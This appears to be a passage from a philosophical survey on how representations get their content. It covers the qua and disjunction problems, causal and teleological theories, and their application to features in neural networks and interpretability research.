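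Papic replies that this gives too many answers. On a simple account, a property of the cause is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. The heat passes this test, but so do the thickness of the glass and the shape of the beaker. This isn't a problem for the beaker, because a breakage can depend on several properties, but "elephant" has to refer to one kind. Adam would not have said anything if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, so its size and location also pass the test, yet "elephant" doesn't mean "large thing near Adam".

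Adam's intentions also affect which properties are causally relevant to the dubbing. He might have resolved to give the name "elephant" to the next animal he saw, in which case he would have given a mouse the same name, and the animal's being an elephant made no difference. Without any intention to name something, he would have stayed silent. Papic concludes that if the content of the intention is among the causes, a causal theorist has little reason to deny that it helps fix the reference, which is the hybrid theory again. This is a good objection to using causal relevance alone, though a causal theorist could still look for a stricter relation that only one property has.

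Reinikainen offers such a relation, borrowing from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau the idea of a *super-explanatory property*, which explains most of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. For water it is the molecular structure, and for cats it is roughly their genetic material together with their evolutionary and individual history. A person who names a cat perceives properties such as whiskers and hunting behaviour. Being a cat explains nearly all of these, while having whiskers doesn't explain the rest, so "cat" doesn't mean "whiskered thing". Being a mammal explains some of them, but too few. People could still name animals in general by pointing at enough different species that only being an animal explains what they perceive in common.

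This measure works well against kinds that are too broad but less well against kinds that are too narrow. A cat's being Siamese explains everything that its being a cat explains, and also explains its markings, so both properties seem to qualify. Reinikainen acknowledges that a set of perceived properties might have more than one super-explanatory property and leaves the case for further study. Reinikainen also says that the account doesn't distinguish a whole cat from a brief stretch of its life, because both would have the same effects on the namer.

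### Kinds that the first naming leaves open

Causal and hybrid theorists agree that a successful naming settles what the term applies to, even if scientists take centuries to find out. Schloeder rejects this and defends Friedrich Waismann's view that words have *open texture*, meaning that cases can turn up that their existing meaning doesn't settle. "Mother" used to apply to women who both provided the egg and carried the child. Once doctors could transfer embryos, one woman could provide the egg and another could carry the child, and the earlier meaning of "mother" didn't determine which of them it applied to. Because a causal theorist might reply that nobody introduced "mother" by pointing at samples, Schloeder turns to the chemical elements and argues that the discovery of isotopes presented chemists with a similar choice.

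Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, agree that the first naming doesn't settle which kind a word refers to, but want to keep the verdict that sixteenth-century speakers referred to H₂O. They argue that appealing to the essences of natural kinds doesn't help, because a tiger would have one essence as a tiger, another as a mammal and another as an animal. The namer would have to intend one level of a single hierarchy, and scientists don't work with a single hierarchy. "Newtonian fluid", for example, belongs to both physics and chemistry. They propose instead that the descriptions of later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. This allows the earlier speakers to be wrong, but it makes what a word refers to today depend on future science.

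### Testing how people use a new kind term

Thought experiments about demons and distant planets depend on what philosophers find natural to say. Devitt and Porter, who hoped to vindicate the causal theory, instead tested how other people use a term. They told online participants a story about "catoblepas". In the story, researchers in the Middle Ages gave this name to what they described as bull-like animals with scales on their backs, poisonous breath and heads too heavy to lift. No such animal has ever existed, and historians later discovered that the researchers had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them. A description theory implies that there are no catoblepas, because nothing fits the description, while the causal theory implies that catoblepas are wildebeests.

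One group wrote down what textbooks should say about catoblepas. The experimenters could classify 53 of the 80 answers. Other groups judged whether a statement was true or false, or chose between two statements.

| Task | People counted | Share who took catoblepas to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Write what textbooks should say | 53 | 57% |
| Judge "were real animals that were falsely described" | 38 | 89% |
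| Judge "did not really exist" | 40 | 17.5% |
| Choose between two such statements | 38 | 58% |

Neither the 57% nor the 58% differs significantly from 50%. Two more people in the last group chose both statements. When people saw only one statement, they mostly agreed with it, whichever it was. A general tendency to agree can't fully explain this, because its effect was only about ten percentage points in earlier research. In a further test, 62 people judged both statements in turn, and 31 contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. One wrote that the catoblepas "did not exist, but was an actual animal that was inaccurately described in history".

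Devitt and Porter concluded that their test was faulty. The participants had first seen the word "catoblepas" only a minute earlier, so it had no settled meaning in their language that the experiment could reveal. Devitt and Porter still take the answers as indirect evidence that descriptions and causal history both play a part in reference, and they drop the assumption that one theory fits every kind term. The reference of "echidna" as biologists use it seems to be causal, because biologists classify animals by ancestry or genes and would count a spineless echidna as an echidna. "Predator" seems to refer by description, and "salmon", which matters to cooks as well as to biologists, may be a hybrid.

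In a postscript they discuss experiments by Jussi Haukioja and colleagues that used familiar words such as "tiger". The participants in these experiments did require things with the same name to share a deep structure, as Kripke and Putnam predicted, though the scenarios were again set on imaginary planets.

These results provide little evidence about the echidna. The participants decided whether a false description prevents a word from referring to the animals that prompted it. Nobody asked them whether "catoblepas", if it refers to anything, refers to wildebeests or to all antelopes.

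### A sign that is never misapplied

A record of correct use, however long, does not settle which kind a word names. Suppose a speaker says "echidna" only when looking at echidnas. Every use is correct if the word means *echidna*, but also if it means *monotreme*, *mammal* or *vertebrate*.

The speaker's silences are more informative. If she says nothing when she sees a cow, the word probably doesn't mean *mammal*, assuming that she would say it whenever it applied. But if she lives where there are echidnas and no platypuses, every monotreme she sees will be an echidna, so neither her words nor her silences can show whether she means *echidna* or *monotreme*. Sixteenth-century speakers on Earth likewise never misapplied "water" to XYZ, because they never encountered any. And no change of surroundings would show whether she means an echidna or the front of an echidna still attached to the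 rest, since nobody can encounter one without the other.

The qua problem therefore differs from the disjunction problem, which arises when the wrong things sometimes trigger a sign. Some philosophers try to solve the disjunction problem by asking whether the mistaken uses depend on the correct ones. But even a method that identified every error would not determine which of several contents an error-free record supports. Likewise, testing a feature on 10,000 dogs instead of 100 does not help determine whether it denotes *dog* or *member of the dog family*, since every dog is both.

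### Output units have namers and internal features don't

A network trained on labelled pictures has something close to a namer for each of its outputs. The annotators who label the pictures follow an instruction such as "mark every picture that shows a dog". They learned "dog" from other speakers, and the output borrows its reference from their use of the word. The instruction also supplies the description that hybrid theorists ask for, because it specifies a kind of animal rather than a texture or a part.

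Differences in this description can give identical networks different contents. Suppose two teams have the same pictures of dogs, cats and birds. One calls the first class "dog", and the other calls it "neither cat nor bird". Both sort the pictures the same way, so if they also start from the same random weights and train the same way, they get identical networks. Each team then shows its network a teapot, and each network puts it in the first class. That is a mistake by the first team's description but correct by the second team's.

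The output inherits a standard for judging it. If every dog in the training pictures stood on grass, the output might respond to grass, and we would call that an error because of the annotators' description. The standard can also have gaps of the kind Waismann described. For example, annotators who never saw a cartoon dog may not have decided whether one counts as a dog.

No one gives such an instruction for a feature in the middle of the network, whether it is a neuron or comes from a sparse autoencoder. A researcher may later look at the pictures that activate a feature most and call it "the dog feature", but this label does not make the feature stand for dogs. The researcher can be wrong, just as a zoologist who calls a bird's cry its "hawk alarm" can be wrong about what the cry is for. Another feature, such as one for animals, cannot supply the missing description either, unless something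 has already settled what that feature stands for.

Purely causal accounts have a better chance here, because some of them don't depend on a namer's thoughts. Jutronić describes two that rely on the brain. Penelope Maddy suggested in 1984 that a person who names a triangle names the triangle and not its corners because a group of nerve cells has formed that responds to the whole figure. Dan Ryder asked in 2004 whether a cell in the cortex that responds to horses stands for horses or for animals, and answered that it depends on how the cell acquired its response. If the cell adjusted its connections because manes, hooves and neighing tend to go together, it stands for horses, since animals in general share only more abstract properties, such as moving by themselves. Ryder's answer relies on a particular theory of how cortical cells learn, so it does not automatically apply to a network that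 learns by another rule.

Reinikainen's measure could also apply to a feature. Suppose a feature responds to snouts, floppy ears and paws. Being a dog explains why an animal has all three together, while being neither a cat nor a bird explains none of them. This is a reason to prefer *dog* to the complement reading even if every picture shows a dog, a cat or a bird. But it doesn't rule out *terrier* if all the dogs in the pictures are terriers, and it helps little with a feature that responds only to snout texture, because there is no combination of properties to explain.

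Papic's objection carries over too, since the feature's firing also depends on the lighting, the size of the dog in the picture and every earlier layer of the network. With Adam, an intention could at least narrow down these causes. Devitt and Sterelny later suggested that, below the level of intentions, a perceptual state can be about rabbits and not mammals because its biological function is to represent rabbits. For a network feature, training would have to supply that function instead of evolution.

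## Causal theories and the disjunction problem

A feature inside a network has causes, even though nobody named it. From the 1970s, several philosophers hoped to explain what a mental state is about by its causes alone, without relying on anyone's earlier thoughts or intentions. Dennis Stampe, who helped start this work in 1977, used the example of a photograph. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she, not Trudy, played the right part in producing it.

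On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. If dogs reliably make a group of nerve cells fire, the firing means *dog*, and the same would apply to a feature in a network. But this theory does not allow for mistakes.

### Why error becomes impossible

If a distant fox also makes a person's nerve cells fire, distant foxes are among the causes of the state. The simple theory then implies that the state means "dog or distant fox", so the person has made no mistake. On this theory, anything else that triggers the state also becomes part of its meaning. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why the state means "dog", and so misrepresents the fox, rather than "dog or distant fox".

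Jerry Fodor made the problem famous. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) starts from the fact that only real things can be causes, so a picture can resemble a unicorn but can't be caused by one. Suppose a thought is about the situation that caused it, and is true if that situation holds. Then whenever the thought occurs, the situation has occurred too, so false thoughts would be impossible. Fodor still considered causal theories the best hope for a science of the mind.

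Replacing causes with correlations doesn't explain error either. As Fodor points out, a correlation can be weak or strong, but there is no such thing as a *miscorrelation*. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip what she sees. At first she reaches to the wrong side. Her visual system still carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so measuring the amount of information would not reveal her error.

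A researcher who applied the simple theory to a network would list everything that makes a feature fire. The list would help predict the feature's behaviour, but if it is also the feature's content, the feature can never misfire.

A better theory has to exclude several kinds of cause. Besides distant foxes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists drugs and electrodes (which can make nerve cells fire with no dog around), questions such as "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", and the dog's image on the retina.

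### Normal conditions

Stampe's remedy was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a tree might add no ring in a terrible year. Likewise, a state could mean whatever causes it in good light, at a reasonable distance and in an undrugged perceiver, so a fox that caused it in fog would no longer count as part of its meaning.

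Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions excludes too little, because retinal images of dogs and questions about Fido can also cause the state in those conditions. Fodor also asked why a state that only dogs cause in good light should mean *dog* and not *dog in good light*. Even if, in good light, the state means *dog*, it might mean *dog or fox* in the dark, where both animals cause it. To say that it still means *dog* in the dark, we need a reason to treat good light as the standard.

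The corresponding check on a network compares clear pictures with degraded ones. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of clear dogs, on no clear foxes, and on 30% of heavily blurred foxes. The researcher has learned to trust the feature less on blurred pictures, but the result fits "dog, with errors when the picture is blurred" and "dog when the picture is clear, dog or fox when it is blurred" equally well. Clear pictures also may not be the normal ones for a network, since its training pictures may have included thousands of blurred ones.

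The check is more useful when its result contradicts a label. If the feature also fires on clear, close-up images of foxes, it may stand for members of the dog family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same suggestion about a person who confuses dogs and foxes in good conditions.

### A learning period

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its meaning while the learner is being trained. A teacher makes sure the signals are strong and clear, so the learner develops a state that responds selectively to dogs. The meaning is fixed after training, so if a fox later sets off the state, the learner has made a mistake.

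Fodor had two objections to Dretske's account. First, learning has no clear end, since children use words rightly and wrongly for years before they settle down. Second, a fox that sets off the learner's state just after training would also have set it off just before training ended. So we might as well say that the learner learned to detect dogs or foxes, and that there is no mistake. Dretske couldn't reply that the teacher meant the learner to pick out dogs, because he wanted to explain how states get their meaning in the first place.

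The first objection matters less for a network, because its weights stop changing at a known step unless someone trains it further. Researchers can also actually run Fodor's thought experiment, because developers often save copies of a network during training. A researcher can load the last copy before the final update and show it the fox. A single update usually changes the weights very little, so the feature will almost certainly fire in both that copy and the final network. This result would confirm Fodor's premise, but it would not settle whether the feature denotes *dog* or *dog or fox*.

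A researcher could also continue training with foxes included. If the annotators label the foxes "not dog", the feature may stop firing on them, or later layers may learn to discount it. Labeling them "dog" creates no such pressure. The experiment shows how easily the network can learn the distinction, but the annotators have decided which answer is correct. Relying on their decision is acceptable for an output unit, but not for an internal feature, because nobody labels its activations.

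### Asymmetric dependence

In 1987 Fodor offered a theory that needs neither special conditions nor a special period. His idea was that some causes depend on others. Foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do, and because foxes look like dogs. Dogs, on the other hand, would set it off even if foxes never did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, a state means *dog* if:

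1. it is a law that dogs cause the state
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round
3. this dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of which cause came first

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at a bell only because food already made it salivate, but salivating is not a thought about food.

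In the fox example, if dogs stopped setting off the state, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped, perhaps because the person had learned to look for bushy tails, dogs would still set it off. So, according to the theory, the state means *dog*, and applying it to the fox is a mistake. The theory also rules out *dog or fox* as the meaning. The law that dogs or foxes cause the state depends on the law that dogs cause it, but dogs could go on causing it after the broader law had failed.

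#### Breaking the links in a network

A researcher can try this on a network by switching off parts of it. Suppose earlier detectors for snouts, floppy ears and paws each give 1 when they find their target and 0 otherwise, and the dog feature computes:

*f = ReLU(snout + ears + paws − 1.5)*

The feature fires when at least two of the three detectors are active. A dog in full view activates all three. A distant fox activates the snout and paw detectors, and so does a dog whose ears are behind a fence.

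| Detectors switched off | Dog in full view | Distant fox | Dog with hidden ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fires | fires | fires |
| Snout | fires | silent | silent |
| Ears | fires | fires | fires |
| Paws | fires | silent | silent |
| Any two | silent | silent | silent |

Every change that silences the feature on dogs in full view also silences it on foxes, but switching off the snout or paw detector silences it on foxes and not on those dogs. The feature's response to foxes therefore depends on its response to dogs in full view, and not the reverse, as Fodor's theory requires. But exactly the same changes silence the feature on the dog with hidden ears as on the fox. If this pattern shows that firing on the fox is a mistake, then firing on this dog is a mistake too, and the feature stands for *dog in full view*. In this network, Fodor's test picks out the inputs that provide the most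 cues, which do not include all dogs.

The example also bears on a common complaint that the theory doesn't explain why the fox's effect on the state should depend on the dog's. Explaining this by our association of foxes with dogs assumes that the state already means *dog*. In the small network, the fox shares some of the dog's cues, which explains the pattern without appeal to meaning. But then both effects depend on the cue detectors, and neither really depends on the other.

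Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different problem in 1994. An electrode could presumably make the nerve cells fire even if dogs couldn't, which violates the second condition. If electrodes can produce almost any state this way, the theory applies to almost nothing. Researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks when they set a feature's activation by hand. For Fodor's theory to apply to a feature, we would have to count only causes that arrive through the input.

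#### Images of dogs

Even causes that arrive through the input create a problem, because dogs affect the state only by way of images. In the simplest case, every dog produces the same image on the retina. If that image stopped setting off the state, dogs would stop setting it off too. But if dogs began to look different, the old image would still set it off. The dog's link to the state depends on the image's link, but not the reverse, so the theory implies that the state means the image.

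In reality, dogs produce many different images, as well as sounds. The link from dogs to the state would survive the loss of any single image, and the link from each image would survive if dogs looked different. No link is then fundamental, so the state has no meaning under the theory.

An image classifier raises the same difficulty because it receives only pixels. Every feature would respond identically to a photograph of a dog and a computer-generated picture with the same pixels. A researcher could break the link between dogs and the feature by changing how dogs look, but the feature would still respond to the old pictures. Any feature that responds to pictures of dogs would do the same, so the result doesn't help decide whether this one stands for the animal.

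#### Two kinds that look the same

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't tell them apart and called both jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from setting off a person's "jade" state would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because this dependence is symmetric, on this theory the state can't mean *jadeite* or *nephrite*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can't mean *jade* either, because breaking the link with either mineral would also break the link with jade. The theory therefore implies that the state meant nothing, even though people in that state were plainly thinking about something.

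Two species that look identical in photographs would produce the same result in a network, because every change would affect the feature's response to both. This would show that the feature can't distinguish the species, but not whether the feature stands for one of them and is often wrong, or for both and is always right.

### The most effective cause

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory covers only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. Under this theory, a state means the kind that sets it off most reliably, even if another kind has set it off more often in total. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a state occurs in four of six encounters with one kind, three of three with a second, and one of four with a third, so it means the second kind.

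This rules out the fox, because foxes set off the dog state only on dark nights and *dog or distant fox* is not a natural kind. Electrodes aren't a problem either, since the theory counts only things that have actually happened to a person, and most people have never had an electrode in their brain. Questions are harder to exclude, because a child who has met few pigs may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig.

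For a network, Rupert's measure is the feature's firing rate on each class, which is easy to calculate. But it tends to favour narrow classes. If a feature fires on 99% of spaniels and 81% of terriers, and the pictures contain equal numbers of each, it fires on 90% of the dogs, so "spaniel" scores higher than "dog". This will happen whenever the breeds have different rates, because their average is lower than the highest rate. A researcher could exclude breeds from the list of kinds, but the list would then largely determine what the feature denotes, which brings back the qua problem.

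A single property can also set off several different symbols, a complication that Mariano describes in *Double Disjunctivitis* as the other half of the disjunction problem. A dog might activate one feature for dogs, one for animals and one for fur, all with a firing rate of 100%.

### The cow at night

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on any of these theories. The same problem has since appeared in interpretability research. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) on the forum LessWrong, discusses a network that removes noise from pictures. When the network is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, its horse feature becomes active, and it cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse.

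They argue that most interpretability methods would mishandle this feature, because those methods look for something that is active if and only if horses are present. A real horse feature that is sometimes wrong won't meet that standard, so researchers might call it polysemantic even though it stands only for horses. The dialogue suggests asking instead what training selected the feature to do.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejected that suggestion and proposed a simpler test, on which the firing is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the activation may simply mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the flashlight reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

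This idea is attractive partly because a researcher can test it by changing the feature's activation and seeing which predictions change. It also suits networks that learn by predicting, since the next word or the missing pixels provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the network.

But good training tends to make the mistakes disappear. Suppose the horse feature fires on 1,000 pictures, of which 950 show horses and 50 show cows at night, and a later layer has no other information. A common training penalty is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The layer gets the lowest average penalty, about 0.29 bits, by matching the actual proportions and predicting a horse with 95% probability and a cow with 5%. If a 50–50 prediction shows that the feature means "horse or cow at night", it is hard to see why a 95–5 prediction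 doesn't. We could say that 95% is confident enough for each cow to count as a mistake, but then we need a cut-off, and the commenter doesn't provide one.

The test can also attribute an error to the wrong part of the network. If a later layer has wrongly learned that horses have horns, the horse feature can fire on a real horse and still lead to a bad prediction. If the only prediction is that the animal has four legs, firing on the cow doesn't make the prediction wrong, though it still looks like a mistake. A prediction of "brown fur" also has content, which someone could read as "brown fur, or whatever a cow has at night". There is a fixed standard only at the output, where training compares the prediction with data.

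Even that standard may be the wrong one. Petersen points out in the dialogue that a language model that produces the false sentence "the earth is flat" may still be predicting the next words well.

#### Simplicity and the task

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) raises a similar problem with the example of a network that almost follows a simple algorithm for judging whether two things are the same, but treats one unequal pair as equal. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair, but a second algorithm that includes the exception describes the network perfectly and implies no misrepresentation. To call the response an error, we have to prefer the simpler, less accurate description.

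One reason they give is that simple descriptions may predict new cases better. We could test this on the horse feature by showing the network a moose and a large dog at night. If the feature fires on these as well, "horse or cow at night" needs two more items, while "horse, but unreliable in the dark" already allowed for them. This would be a good reason to use the simpler description, but it is less clear that it makes that description true of the network, since "large dark shape, or horse" would have predicted the same results.

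Baker and colleagues suggest looking at the task. Suppose a face-selective area of the brain responded identically to faces and to electric outlets that resemble them. (They note that the real responses differ.) Correlation alone would imply that the area represents "faces or outlets", but if its task is to identify other humans, its response to an outlet is an error. An assumption about the decoder, the process that reads the activity, can also allow for error. Even if the two patterns of activity are separable in principle, a simple decoder may sometimes confuse them, and we could count those cases as misrepresentations. Whether a response counts as an error therefore depends on how we describe the task or the decoder, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have several descriptions.

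#### Whose mistake it is

A researcher should check whether the network itself is in error before calling a firing a mistake. Another commenter on the dialogue gives the example of a sparse autoencoder's cat feature that also fires on raccoons. The network may confuse the two animals, or the autoencoder's training may have produced an imprecise feature while the network's own cat detector works well. Later layers may also correct the error. If the network never behaves as though a raccoon were a cat, the feature's firing is poor evidence that the network has misrepresented anything.

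A third commenter doubts that a network needs parts that each detect only one kind of thing. Training rewards the performance of the whole network, so a network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that each respond to horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. In that case there may be no fact about which of a part's firings are mistakes.

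### When different networks agree

If many networks independently develop the same responses, they may represent the same things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that as models get larger and better, their activations become more alike, even when the models have different designs or are trained on different kinds of data. They propose that this happens because the models are all approximating a single underlying reality.

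Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this evidence can't show what the activations represent. It comes from kernel alignment, which measures how similar each model's activations are on every pair of inputs, then checks whether pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. This describes how the models organise their inputs, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If two networks both fire on dogs and distant foxes, their activations will align whether both mistake the foxes for dogs or both detect "dog or distant fox".

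A little algebra shows how much this kind of comparison can miss. Take a feature *f* with average activation *m*, and measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their activations after subtracting the average:

*K(x, y) = (f(x) − m)(f(y) − m)*

Another network could have the feature *g = 1 − f*, whose average is 1 − *m*. Subtracting its average gives *g(x) − (1 − m) = −(f(x) − m)*. The two minus signs cancel in the product, so both networks have the same *K* for any given pair of inputs. By this measure, a feature that fires only on dogs and a feature that fires on everything except dogs match perfectly.

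Landau and Keren also cite a follow-up study by Gröger and colleagues. They say it proves that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and that much of the reported agreement disappears after a correction for this. They take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but the two problems are different. A better statistical method can remove accidental agreement, but it would not remove the agreement between the dog-and-fox networks.

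Landau and Keren recommend studying what an activation does in a particular task, including which later parts of the network use it. For the two networks that fire on foxes, that would mean checking whether any later part processes a fox differently from a dog.

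## Theories that fix content by function

Baker and colleagues could call a face area's response to an electric outlet an error only by describing the area's task, and somebody has to choose that description. Several philosophers have looked for tasks that don't depend on anyone's choice, and biology seems to supply them. For example, the heart's task was already to pump blood before anybody studied hearts. *Teleological* theories of content, or teleosemantics, hold that a mental state's meaning depends on functions of this kind.

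### Functions and malfunctions

Most teleological theorists hold that a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Philosophers call these functions *selected functions*. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive and reproduce, so the noise isn't a function of the heart.

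Because a selected function depends on the past, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin but is too damaged to secrete any. If the gland's function were whatever it does now, it could not malfunction. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers it important that devices cannot always perform their functions. Functions can also lapse. An emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Because these theories rely on history, they have the odd consequence that Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of himself that forms by chance, would have no functions and therefore no thoughts about anything.

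In 1986, Fred Dretske used functions to explain how representations can be wrong. In his terms, a state *indicates* dogs if, under suitable conditions, it occurs only when a dog is there. A state therefore cannot indicate a dog when none is there, but it can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform it, just as a gland can fail to perform its function of secreting melatonin.

Dretske illustrated a difficulty for these theories with marine bacteria that need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Both descriptions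 of the function are reasonable, because selection favoured the magnets for finding low oxygen by way of the magnetic field.

### What the frog's state might mean

The standard example in this debate is the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes at the right distance. The target is often a fly, but the frog's visual system cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet of the same size and speed. The brain state that connects seeing the target to striking at it might mean *fly*, *food*, *small dark moving thing*, or a combination of these.

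The candidates differ in what counts as a mistake. Each row of the table lists something that triggers the state. Because the moth is large and pale, it would trigger the state only through some fault.

| What sets off the state | *Fly* | *Food* | *Small dark moving thing* | *Small dark moving food* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Small dark edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct | correct |
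| Pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| Large pale edible moth | mistaken | correct | mistaken | mistaken |

Counting how often the frog snaps at each of these would not determine which column is correct. A teleological theory has to determine that by explaining what the frog's visual system, or the tongue it guides, is for.

### Fodor's objection and "selection for"

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose, as an unrealistic simplification, that flies are the only small dark moving things in the frog's pond. Frogs that snap at flies then catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring as frogs that snap at small dark moving things. We can therefore say equally well that the detector's function is to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things. If its content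 depends on which description we prefer, natural selection hasn't determined it.

*Against Darwinism* by Fodor distinguishes selecting something from selecting *for* something. He imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, so she selects flowers with elaborate roots, but she selects *for* price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor sees no way for it to select *for* flies rather than specks when the two always coincide.

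The usual reply is that two properties can differ in their causal effects even when no mind distinguishes them. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated this with a toy that holds small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls on its top level. The holes between levels get smaller toward the bottom, so shaking the toy sends only the small red balls to the lowest level. The toy selects red balls, but it selects for smallness, because a small blue ball would also have fallen through and a large red one would not.

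*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) defines selection for a trait as the trait's causing organisms to have greater reproductive success. Saying that a trait was selected for is therefore an ordinary causal claim, which biologists can test. For example, animals would die if their hearts thumped without pumping, but they would be fine if their hearts pumped silently. When two genes always occur together, biologists similarly separate their effects by disabling each gene in turn and then both. The effects they discover don't depend on the experimenters' minds.

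This is a good answer to Fodor's general claim that selection cannot distinguish coextensive properties. In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Shapiro adds that evolutionary explanations already depend on how we describe an animal's state. Only under some descriptions does the state solve a problem that affects survival, and biologists need such descriptions to make the generalisations of foraging theory, the study of how animals look for food.

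Kim Sterelny, Ruth Millikan and others tried to apply Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" to the frog. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reconstructs their reasoning. Frogs wouldn't have evolved to detect dark specks if the specks had been pellets, and they would have evolved to detect red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They conclude that the frog's state is about flies, and that detecting specks is only the frog's way of finding them.

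The problem is that the same reasoning supports broader contents than *fly*. If flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was. Sterelny concluded that the frog's state means *fly*, while Millikan concluded that it means *food*. Goode and Griffiths (1995) argued in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* that if food had not increased frogs' chances of leaving offspring, selection would have favoured pursuing whatever did. By this reasoning, the state means *fitness-enhancing thing*, and so does every other state that evolved because it was useful.

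Goode and Griffiths blamed a confusion of levels. It makes sense to ask whether a toy sorts balls by colour or by size, but not whether it sorts them by colour or by redness. Artiga replies that the frog's case is different, because nothing can be red without having a colour, whereas a dark speck can be inedible and food can be pale. But Artiga agrees that the argument about the frog isn't Sober's. In the test on hearts, the heart stays the same while we remove the pumping or the thumping. But a frog that detected red triangles would have a different visual system, and what would have favoured that system is poor evidence about what favoured the real one.

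### Both the speck and the meal

If we apply Sober's test properly, two facts contributed to the selection of the frog's detector. It responded to small dark moving things, and those things were food. The frog would have starved if the detector had stopped responding to them, or if they had stopped being food while the frog's visual system stayed the same. Detecting specks was not a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, because it was how frogs got fed.

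The argument no longer depends on the overlap between flies and specks. Detecting specks and getting fed would both have helped to cause selection even if half the specks in the pond were seeds and much of the food were pale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example from Karen Neander, in which a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen. They can therefore climb higher, reach richer pasture, and become healthier and better at escaping predators. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects, so it is unclear which one is its function.

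Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes the candidate contents as a ladder. The frog detects specks in order to detect flies, and detects flies in order to find food. Following Neander, Bergman calls contents near the bottom "low" and those near the top "high". Manolo Martínez has pointed out that each end has an advantage. Suppose the state occurs 100 times, 95 times in response to a small dark moving thing and 5 times through a fault, with no food present. Of the 95 things, 60 are edible. The state is right 95 times if it means *small dark moving thing* and only 60 times if it means *food*. But every correct *food* state offers the frog a meal, while only 60 of the 95 correct *small dark moving thing* states do, or about 63%. Selection alone gives no reason to prefer the content that is accurate more often to the one that is more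 useful when accurate.

### The cause, the need and the combination

#### Neander and the producer

Neander's theory concerns the frog's visual system, which produces the state. A visual system has the function of going into certain states in response to certain causes, and on her theory each state means the cause it is supposed to respond to. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition, since edible and inedible specks affect it in the same way. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so the state means *small dark moving thing*.

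The light that a speck reflects and its image on the retina are also among the state's causes. Neander therefore adds a condition for *distal* content, meaning content about things out in the world and not about the links that connect them to the brain. On her theory, a perceptual state means C, and not a nearer link in the chain such as C's image, if:

1. selection favoured the perceptual system for producing the state in response to C
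2. if selection also favoured it for producing the state in response to the nearer link, this was because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round

The frog responds to light as a means of responding to specks, so the second condition excludes the light. It does not exclude specks in favor of food, even though the frog responds to specks as a means of getting food, because food as such never meets the first condition.

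Carolyn Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second condition fits Neander's basic idea. If a state means whatever sets it off, the light is a better candidate than the speck, and the condition can exclude the light only by appealing to purposes. Peter Schulte defends the theory's consistency but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases, and perhaps also for smell.

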